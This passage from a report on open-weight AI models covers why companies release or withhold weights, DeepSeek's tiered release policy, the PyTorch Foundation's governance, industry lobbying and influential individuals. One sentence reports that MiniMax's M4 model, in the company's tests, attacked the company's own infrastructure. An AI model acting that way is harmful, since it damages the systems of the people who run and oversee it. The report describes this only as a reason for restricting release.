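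OpenAI said the larger gpt-oss model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which it was then selling, so the release put some revenue at risk. But two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba were also already giving away good models, so some potential o4-mini customers had a free alternative. This considerably reduced the revenue OpenAI stood to lose. The release also let OpenAI reach organisations that won't send their data to an outside service, and developers who might otherwise have built on Chinese models. Altman also presented gpt-oss as an American foundation for others to build on.

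### Google, Amazon and Mistral

Google has published its smaller Gemma models since 2024, but never a flagship Gemini. It first released Gemma under its own terms, which included a list of banned uses, and later moved to the Apache 2.0 license. Google has drawn a similar line before, in a memo that praised openness but made an exception for the code behind search and advertising. *What comes next with open models*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, recalls the investor Bill Gurley's 2011 argument that Google gave away Android and Chrome so that no other company could get between it and its search users.

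Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December 2026 is close to a textbook case of a company making a complement to its products cheaper. Amazon sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). It also reports that anyone may download, run and modify Ergo for free under Amazon's licence and acceptable-use policy, or use it on Amazon's cloud for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

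Amazon's chips give it some protection against other clouds taking the hosting business. Its standard service produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 chips, and a limited preview called Turbo reaches 2,200 with the help of the newer Trainium3SR chip. Other companies can host Ergo, and Amazon supplies software to help them, but they can't buy the same chips for their own data centres. How much this protects Amazon depends on whether customers will pay for speed, and Amazon hasn't yet announced a price for Turbo.

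Ergo also puts little of Amazon's existing revenue at risk. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on models and chips, said that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models". Customers who need the best models will keep paying for closed ones, many of them through Amazon. Demand for open models is growing, too. Their share of traffic on a service run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to Millward.

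Mistral is harder to explain this way, because it sells access to its models and has no comparable business besides that. The Paris company became known in 2023 for publishing small models under Apache 2.0. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed service and described it as second only to GPT-4 among models available that way. As competitors pulled ahead, it went back to releasing its largest models openly, with Large 3 in December 2025 and the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. By then it had little lead to protect. On the DeepSWE coding test, Amazon measured Large 4 at 59.1, against 69.5 for GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download.

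### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have all released the weights of models at or near the top of their range. Alibaba moved towards openness as its models improved. It sold Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025, but in August 2026 it announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, a week after launching the paid service, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Alibaba can still earn money from its cloud business, which the three start-ups lack.

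Limited access to chips is one plausible reason. Interconnects notes that the leading Chinese laboratories constantly complain about a shortage of computing power. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world loses less by letting foreign hosts serve them. The shortage doesn't explain why a company would let those hosts keep all the revenue, and Moonshot no longer does. Interconnected thinks Moonshot will probably get a share of revenue from its K3 deals with large hosts, which would help as it prepares to go public. The newsletter also sees a new risk, since the US government is debating how to discourage Americans from using Chinese models and could block payments to Moonshot much more easily than it could stop people from downloading a file.

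Chinese companies also release weights openly because many foreign customers won't send data to a service hosted in China. With open weights, these customers can run the model on their own machines or use a local host. Alibaba's chairman made a similar pitch in Turin in October 2026, calling open source Europe's only route to independence, according to Constantin. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than those of any other country, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a state-media article that cites the hub's data. But openness hasn't removed the distrust. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones are usually released first.

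Many of these users will pay anyway. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding subscriptions, and Interconnects reports very high demand for them even though the models are free to download. Releasing a model therefore costs a company less than it seems if its customers are mainly individuals and small teams.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has put more weight on recruitment and conviction. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that closed models offer only a temporary defence against competitors, that a company's lasting advantage is its people, and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Founders have good reason to say such things whether or not they believe them, but DeepSeek's actions have been consistent with Liang's account. It has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets any host sell the model without paying DeepSeek. The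 company could also afford to forgo those payments because it grew out of a profitable hedge fund that Liang co-founded.

The Chinese government encourages open release, but this probably explains less of companies' behavior than foreign commentary often assumes. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the speech also called for security and control, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think the rules might soon change. DeepSeek was publishing models well before Xi's speech, and ByteDance, under the same government, kept its main Doubao models closed in 2025. So the state seems to have permitted and praised a strategy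 that some companies had already chosen for themselves.

### Are Chinese companies starting to hold back?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could lead it to withhold its strongest models. Under the policy, a model cleared for DeepSeek's own service needs a separate approval before the company can publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will test each candidate without the safeguards that surround its hosted service, since those don't travel with the weights. It will look at four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each danger:

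- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the standard safety evaluation.
- L2: it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must do further analysis and put stricter mitigations in place.
- L3: it matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if the remaining risk is clearly below the company's limits, with a margin to spare.

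An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any release of weights at L2 or L3. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts if needed.

The first two tiers depend on what others have released, so a model's tier can change even if its capabilities don't. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, for example, a DeepSeek model in L2 could drop to L1. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge how much harm one more release would add, but it also means a company can justify each release by pointing to someone else's.

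DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same policy and has not yet announced that it is withholding a model under these rules, so the policy doesn't show that the company is moving away from open releases. But L3 covers exactly the models that would be worth most as paid services. If DeepSeek withholds one, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because of danger or revenue. 刘 also doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

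MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, has gone further than Moonshot, which cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro but still published the weights of its best model. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public release of its M4 model and will provide them only to a limited set of research institutions in China, Ma (2026) reported on 8 December in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. In MiniMax's tests, the model had broken modern cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure. These are strong safety reasons for the restrictions, but reserving the full model for domestic institutions also serves a national interest.

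### How well the prediction holds

The table sets out where the main companies stood in early December 2026.

| Company | Main source of revenue | What it opens | What it keeps closed | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer, Llama | Muse Wonder, Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Spark Open: agreement for large hosts, label, banned uses. Glimmer: Apache 2.0 |
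| OpenAI | Subscriptions and model access | gpt-oss | Flagship GPT models | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Advertising | Gemma | Gemini | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Ergo | Earlier Nova models | Own free licence with acceptable-use policy |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Chip designs and much of its software | Own permissive licence, no claim on outputs |
| Mistral | Model access and business services | Large 3, Large 4 | Some models, such as Medium 3 in 2025 | Apache 2.0 for Large 3 |
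| DeepSeek | Model access | Its main models | None announced, but strongest now need extra approval | Mainly MIT |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen, including 3.8-Max | Earlier top models, such as Qwen3-Max | Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter model, commercial limits on the largest |
| Moonshot | Model access and coding subscriptions | Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | New models for the first days or weeks | K3: agreement for large hosts, label for large products |
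| Z.ai | Model sales and coding subscriptions | GLM-5 series | No flagship | MIT for GLM-5 |

The prediction fits Nvidia, Amazon, Google, OpenAI since 2020 and Meta since 2023 reasonably well. The clear exceptions are OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 when it had no product to protect, and the start-ups that publish the models they sell.

The start-ups' distance behind the leaders explains most of their release decisions. Every company in the table that releases its best model openly trails the closed leaders, and Mistral and Meta each kept a flagship model closed when they came close to catching up. This is partly the commercial argument, but a company's distance from the leaders predicts its releases better than its source of revenue does. Meta earned its money from advertising throughout and Mistral from selling models, and both changed policy as their distance from the leaders changed.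 If a company like Moonshot or DeepSeek catches up, its decision whether to publish its best model will test this explanation.

National competition explains how companies talk about openness better than it explains which models they open. Altman, Wang and DeSantis have all cited demand for American or trusted suppliers. Yet Anthropic and Amazon, both American, made different choices, as did ByteDance and Moonshot in China. Where nationality does matter, it is often because customers care about it. DeSantis said customers want a US open model because they worry about security, regulation and continuity of supply. That demand gives Amazon a commercial reason to make one.

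Conviction is the hardest motive to measure, and it may matter most where the financial case for openness is least clear. In March 2026 Interconnects argued that very few businesses apart from Nvidia had a real financial reason to build open models, and that most were acting out of "hope, principle, or generosity". It predicted that companies would probably become less open. Meta closed Muse Spark a few weeks later, but Alibaba then opened its largest model, Meta returned with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon released Ergo.

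Part of the reason may be that companies have found an option between open and closed. Moonshot and Meta now let most people use their weights for free but require large hosts to make a deal with them. If hosts comply, a company can publish a model and still earn money when others sell access to it, so it would have less reason to keep its valuable models closed. Nobody has yet tested these licences in court. NVIDIA makes its money from chips no matter who hosts the model, and it lets anyone use its open models commercially and distribute modified versions (NVIDIA, 2026).

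## How companies work together through foundations and alliances

A company usually decides alone which version of a model to release and on what terms. Companies are more willing to share control of the software they all use to build and run models. Some have given such software to non-profit foundations in which their competitors have votes. Others have joined looser alliances, which either write code together or mainly lobby governments.

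PyTorch, free software for building and training AI models, is the best-studied case. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) cites figures showing that almost 70% of machine-learning papers that come with code use it. Meta released PyTorch in 2016 and controlled it until September 2022, when it moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other shared projects. Anyone could already use and copy PyTorch, so the move changed only who could decide its future.

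### Why rivals share a project

Suppose AMD spends heavily on making PyTorch run well on its chips. That work is worth little anywhere else. If Meta alone controls PyTorch, it could later drop support for AMD's chips, or ask for something in return for keeping it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. AMD can foresee this, so it invests less than it otherwise would. A company that only uses PyTorch to build an app has less to fear, because it can keep using the free code whatever Meta decides.

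If this reasoning is right, chip makers should have contributed more to PyTorch once Meta gave up control, and app developers' contributions should have changed little. Yue and Nagle tested this with the public record of code changes from April 2020 to September 2023, which covered 4,138 contributors, including 964 who worked at 72 important outside companies. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% after the move and stayed higher. Chip makers accounted for the increase, while app developers and cloud companies contributed at the same rate as before. Meta's participation fell sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly.

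The hold-up argument predicts this pattern, but ChatGPT came out less than three months after the move and set off a rush for AI chips, which gave chip makers another reason to work on PyTorch. Yue and Nagle got a similar result when they compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's competing software, which makes the rush a less likely explanation. TensorFlow was already losing ground to PyTorch, though, so it may not show what would have happened to PyTorch if Meta had kept it.

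Meta's declining participation also shows that a company has less reason to pay for a project after giving up sole control of it.

### Who controls PyTorch now

Companies buy their seats on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* contains the current charter, amended in January 2026, and these terms:

| Member | Annual fee | Governing board | Technical Advisory Council |
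|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $150,000 | One seat per three members | One seat per three members |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One seat per ten members, up to three | None |
| Associate (non-profits) | Free | One shared seat, if the board allows it | None |

Companies must also pay for Linux Foundation membership. A top-level seat used to cost much less, at $150,000 a year according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Join PyTorch*. Individuals can contribute code without joining.

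Each board representative has one vote. The board sets the budget, oversees marketing and protects the brand, but the charter bars it from managing PyTorch's code, changing its licence or setting the rules for contributors. Its one strong technical power is to remove PyTorch's lead maintainer, who heads the team that runs the code. Removal takes four-fifths of the board, so on a board of fifteen it would need twelve votes, and any four members could block it.

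The Technical Advisory Council coordinates PyTorch with the other projects the foundation now hosts, such as vLLM, which runs models efficiently for many users. It also votes on which projects get a seat on the council and recommends where the foundation should spend money, but it doesn't decide what goes into PyTorch.

That power belongs to a small group of core maintainers, who have the final say on technical decisions. They keep their positions if they change employers. When Alban Desmaison of Meta and Piotr Bialecki of Nvidia joined the group, five of its seven members worked for Meta, according to PyTorch. In May 2026 the core maintainers chose Desmaison as their leader, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. Desmaison still worked for Meta that October, according to Futurum's *PyTorch 2026*.

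Meta also kept practical control over changes to PyTorch. It runs its own products on the newest PyTorch code, and the public copy mirrors one inside the company, so only Meta employees could give changes final approval and add them to the code. Yue and Nagle found that this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the move.

Meta did give up control of PyTorch's trademarks to the Linux Foundation, and it can no longer set the project's overall direction by itself. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists its first fellow board members as AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. All five sell chips or cloud computing, so they earn more when PyTorch works well with their products. Several now also help pay for the computers that test each change to the code.

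The board has since become more international. Lagonsin (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board*, reported that Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon took seats in September 2026, joining Huawei. Nvidia therefore shares a board with Chinese companies that are trying to replace its chips. Under the hold-up argument, these companies would want to join because a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell.

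### Why companies give projects away

PyTorch is unusually large, and smaller projects may have different reasons for joining a foundation. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 AI projects that moved to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. Osborne read the companies' pitches and announcements, collected questionnaires from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

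All 16 maintainers said attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation. One explained that developers at other companies don't like to work on a project that belongs to a potential competitor. Other common reasons were wider adoption (88%), the foundation's help with tasks such as marketing (87%), and shared governance (81%). Fewer maintainers mentioned the company's reputation (75%), faster development (69%), or influence over industry standards (63%).

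Some of the reasons given in the interviews also had little to do with competition. A consulting firm's clients worried about what would happen to its data-science tool, Kedro, if the team behind it disappeared, so shared ownership made the tool easier to sell. The creator of another project, Ludwig, donated it to keep it going after leaving the company where it began. In 38% of the questionnaires, maintainers said developers had driven the decision, and in 44% they said managers had.

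These percentages come from only 16 people who chose to reply, none of whom worked on PyTorch. They also reflect what people hoped for, which didn't always happen. A Kedro maintainer had to reject outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and Ludwig's creator said that training new contributors takes time and money. Osborne was a Linux Foundation contractor at the time, which may have made people more willing to praise it, although Osborne told interviewees the research was independent.

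Several interviewees thought Meta had donated PyTorch to drive Google's TensorFlow out of use, because Google would find it hard to compete with software backed by so many large companies, including its own cloud division. None of them had taken part in Meta's decision, so this is informed guesswork. But it fits the complement argument, because Meta sells neither PyTorch nor cloud computing and loses little by sharing a tool with companies that will help maintain it.

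### How rivals behave inside a shared project

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies cooperate when one of them still runs the project. It compares PyTorch before it moved to a foundation with TensorFlow and with Transformers, a Hugging Face library for downloading and adapting models. The study draws on records of who changed which files up to September 2022 and on interviews with ten developers from outside companies.

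The owner made most of the recorded changes in all three projects. Meta made 84% of those to PyTorch, Google 85% of those to TensorFlow, and Hugging Face 91% of those to Transformers. Yue and Nagle, who covered more of PyTorch's code and a longer period, put Meta's share at 71%. The PyTorch figures may understate Meta's influence, because the second-largest contributor was Quansight, a consultancy that Meta paid to work on the project.

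In PyTorch and TensorFlow, many outside companies worked on the same files as each other, but in Transformers, most worked mainly on files that Hugging Face had also changed, so they were connected mainly through Hugging Face. Working on the same file doesn't prove that two companies cooperated, but the interviews suggest that many did.

Chip makers had the most at stake. One developer said their company met privately with Meta every two weeks to exchange plans for unannounced products. The developer also recalled rivalry between AMD and Nvidia. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the developer's team, the team would urge Meta to keep AMD to its own part of the project. Outsiders could see the resulting code but not the discussions behind it, which made it hard for some of them to contribute.

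Other developers hardly noticed the competition. Several contributed because they had found a bug at work or just enjoyed contributing, and one said a manager was pleased to see them help a Google project their company relied on.

Companies can share code openly while keeping much of their planning secret. The study covers only the period up to PyTorch's move to the foundation, so it doesn't show whether shared governance reduced the private dealing.

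### Alliances beyond PyTorch

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations. It promotes open AI to governments, and its members build shared datasets, testing tools and specialised models such as SemiKong, an open model for the semiconductor industry.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, works more like the PyTorch Foundation. It looks after shared software and standards for AI agents, models that use other programs to carry out tasks. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed its agent goose.

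Anthropic and OpenAI compete, but both gain if every tool works with every model. They can share the methods for connecting tools to models while keeping their weights private. A company's membership in an open-source foundation is therefore weak evidence of whether it supports open-weight models.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with more than 25 other companies, including SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines. Axios reported that the alliance called for open research and for regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". At launch, the alliance was mostly a joint policy position. Whether members later share security tools or testing costs will be a better sign of its importance.

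### The July 2026 letter

Three days earlier, many of the same companies had lobbied policymakers together by publishing a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". By then, parts of the US government had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models, according to an Axios report described by PPC Land. One proposal would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about harming innovation had blocked such plans, but the balance was shifting toward restrictions. A source in the same report said that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every few months, so opponents of open models may have been lobbying too.

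The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They also argued that openness makes AI safer.

Nvidia's version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories. On the day the letter was published, Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. PPC Land counts 77 signatories and dates them to 24 July, but its list includes Google and OpenAI, so the figure must be from a few days later. By August, the list in Microsoft's version of *Open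 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to 273 names.

The table groups the signatories by what they sell, which makes their interests easier to see. It includes some later signatories and all of the first 25 except Mariana Minerals, a mining company.

| Main business | First signatories | Some later signatories | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Groq | More demand for hardware |
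| Cloud computing and business software | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Models to host without paying to train them |
| AI models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | OpenAI, Cohere | Freedom to release weights |
| Products that use models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Atlassian, SAP, Uber | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
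| Tools for sharing, comparing and running models | Hugging Face, Arena | Ollama, LM Studio | More models to offer |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund |
| Non-profits and advocacy | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network | EleutherAI | Progress towards their stated aims |

Most of the first signatories buy AI, host it or sell something that goes with it. Restrictions would raise their costs or shrink their markets, so their signing fits the complement argument. OpenAI and Google fit it less well, but they had little to lose by signing, and it may have helped them answer the charge that closed laboratories wanted the government to remove their competition.

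None of the Chinese developers behind the leading open models appears on either list, and the letter never mentions China. Yet restrictions on Chinese models would have directly hurt many signatories, since American hosting and software companies use those models. In Washington, it was probably easier to defend open weights by calling for American leadership than by defending Kimi or Qwen by name.

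The length of the list is weak evidence that the arguments are right, because signing required so little of the signatories. But it does show that a large part of the American technology industry would have opposed a ban.

### Does sharing spread power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI leaves power with the companies that already hold it. Anyone can download a model or a copy of PyTorch, but building a leading AI system also takes enormous computing power, data, skilled staff and a way to reach customers, most of which a few companies control. When these companies release software or models, others build on their designs, learn their tools and send back improvements. Openness can strengthen the largest companies while making the industry look more competitive than it is.

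The PyTorch Foundation's founding board consisted of Meta and five sellers of chips or cloud computing. A start-up can use PyTorch for free, but to train a large model it will probably have to pay one of those sellers. A leaked Google memo, quoted by Osborne, described the strategy more bluntly, urging Google to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

The claim about free labour is partly right. In Yue and Nagle's data, paid staff made most of the changes to PyTorch's code up to 2024. People with no identified company made only 11%, and some of them may have been employees using private email addresses. But almost 21,000 people with no identified company filed 32% of the reports of bugs and other issues. Volunteers therefore seem to give PyTorch much more free testing than free programming. They get free software in return, and whether that is fair depends partly on how much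 of the resulting profit one thinks they should share.

Defenders of open projects reply that shared governance and the right to copy limit what any one company can do. Hugging Face, for example, once changed the licence of its software for running language models from Apache 2.0 to a more restrictive one without consulting the developers who relied on it. According to a developer interviewed by Osborne and colleagues, several companies responded by copying the last free version and continuing to develop it together. The developer thought a foundation would never have allowed the change.

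Shared software can also make it easier to switch between chips, which could weaken Nvidia's position. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it used a PyTorch tool called Helion to write some of the code that runs the model. In a report published by PyTorch, Meta says the same code worked on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Meta has an interest in that result, but it buys enough chips to have a real reason to want a choice of suppliers.

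These replies show that an owner of open software can't easily trap its users. Power may still be unevenly spread, and the right to copy is less useful when a project is very large. Anyone may copy PyTorch, but people developing a separate version would have to replace Meta's engineers, who write most of the code.

The replies are even weaker for models, because a much better successor usually requires another expensive training run. Shared governance hasn't made up for this either. Osborne found in 2024 that companies had given their AI software to foundations but had not transferred any models for open governance. PyTorch's users have some influence over its future, through the board or by contributing code, while Llama's users had no say when Meta closed Muse Spark.

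## How founders, maintainers and advocates influence open AI

A few people have far more say over open AI than its users do. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so other shareholders could not have overruled him when Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, or when it opened an older version that October. Liang Wenfeng has had similar freedom at DeepSeek because the company grew out of his hedge fund. An ethics committee must now approve DeepSeek's strongest releases, but it includes some of the company's managers, so it is unclear whether it would refuse him.

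Both companies' releases also fit the commercial pattern, in which developers publish their best models while trailing the leaders, so the two men may have used this power for commercial reasons rather than out of conviction.

An executive can also rally other companies. Constantin reported the same day that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had used his first post on X to promote the July 2026 letter defending open weights, and that the post had drawn more than 11 million views. Huang probably brought the letter more attention than a trade association could have, but most of the signatories already had commercial reasons to sign.

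### Advocates and officials

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in Washington that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot take them back. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. They mean that rules written in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competition.

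Sacks defended open models and was close to the president, but other officials pushed in the opposite direction. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regards Chinese distillation of American models as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either. Axios also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, who worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models. Support for open weights therefore doesn't follow party lines, and no single adviser seems to have determined the government's position.

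### Yann LeCun at Meta

A scientist whom a company badly wants to hire can bargain over how open the work will be. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, joined Facebook in December 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR. Around that time, he told Ball in an interview for New York University that he had insisted on keeping his post at the university and staying in New York. He didn't mention openness as a condition, but he later told The Next Web (2020) that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the laboratory, and he made open research central to its work. By 2020 FAIR published almost all its research and released most of its code.

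If openness depended on this freedom rather than a firm promise, Meta could reduce it without breaking an agreement. In 2025 it began requiring FAIR's researchers to submit their work for an additional review before publishing, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. LeCun considered resigning that September, partly over this change, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. He was also unhappy that Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, and he had long doubted that language models were the right path. In November he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, with Meta as a planned partner, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

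Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research division and whom Fortune (2025) called the face of the company's open approach, had already announced in April 2025 that she was stepping down. A year later, after both had left, Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

Two defenders of open models left Meta, but LeCun's departure, at least, looks more like a result of the company closing its models than a cause. Zuckerberg had warned in July 2025 that Meta would be more careful about open releases, and the stricter review also came before LeCun resigned. Meta returned to releasing large models openly in October 2026 without either defender.

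### Lin Junyang and Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team offers a better test, because its best-known advocate of openness left suddenly. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and main public voice, announced his exit on X on 4 March 2026 with the words "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen" (Caixin's *In Profile*, 2026). Several colleagues left with him, including Yu Bowen, who led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

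There are two accounts of why Lin left, and both could be true. 凤凰网's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, attributes his departure to a plan to split the Qwen team into separate units for each stage of training, which he thought would slow the work down. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that managers had also been pressing him over the money spent on open models, especially after smaller Chinese rivals overtook Qwen in coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team cared too much about benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

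Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised staff the next day that the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). But for some months Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max private and released only smaller models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

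On 13 August, Alibaba published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. This was the first time it had opened a model from its top "Max" range, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed in 2024 and 2025, while Lin, a leading advocate of openness, was in charge. It released Qwen3.8 five months after he left.

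This suggests that Lin had more influence on how many smaller models Alibaba released, and how well it supported their users, than on its flagship. Competition may better explain the August release, since Moonshot had published Kimi K3 about two weeks earlier.

In September Alibaba presented Dayiheng Liu, who had worked on Qwen for years but rarely appeared in public, as Qwen's new head. He said that Qwen would stay open and that the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen4 would be the first one released openly. That does not settle what Alibaba will do with the largest version. The company still worries about how departures look. In November it denied a report that Zhou Hao, the current head of post-training, had left, and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

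### How few produce what most people use

Changes inside one team matter to the many outsiders who build on its work. Alibaba says people have downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Qwen's total would then be about seven times Google's and thirteen times Meta's.

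The comparison is rough because Rai describes the 3 billion as six months of downloads, while Liu presented a similar figure without limiting it to six months. One company's servers may also download the same file many times. Alibaba's count of more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen is about double the minimum that Hugging Face reported in August. Even the lower count amounts to hundreds of derivatives, on average, for each of the roughly 460 models Alibaba has released.

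A few people at Alibaba worked on many of these models. Liu contributed to more than 300 of the open releases, according to an admiring commentary from 凤凰网 that gives no detail on how much he did on each. Work on shared software is similarly concentrated, as Meta's dominant share of the work on PyTorch shows.

### EleutherAI

Volunteers have sometimes released important models before companies were willing to. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started a group on the chat service Discord to build an open equivalent. They named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

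The group began by publishing the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, on the last day of 2020. In March 2021 it released its first GPT-Neo models, and in June GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and was then the largest open model of its kind. It released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. These models were much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but anyone could download them, and start-ups soon built on them.

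EleutherAI's volunteers did the work and chose what to release without needing a company's permission, but they depended on companies for computing power, their most expensive input. The group at first turned down funding and used chips that Google lends to researchers. By early 2021 it had accepted computing time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that stood to gain if more people trained models.

Companies in turn used the work of EleutherAI's volunteers. Microsoft and Nvidia, for instance, trained a large model partly on the group's dataset, the Pile. It contained copyrighted books and the subtitles of more than 170,000 YouTube videos, which angered many of their creators when journalists reported it in 2024. The journalists could establish what the dataset contained because EleutherAI had published and documented it. In 2025 the group released a replacement containing only works whose licences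 allow their use in training.

By then EleutherAI's founders no longer ran it. It had become a non-profit in early 2023 under Stella Biderman and two others, and had shifted towards studying how models work, partly because many more organisations were now training and releasing them. The group stayed committed to openness after the change in leadership, probably because openness was the reason it existed.

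### GPT-4chan

One person can also influence open AI by modifying a model that someone else has released. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism and extremism. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, closely imitated the board's users. That June he used a bot to post the model's output there without telling the other users, and put the weights on Hugging Face.

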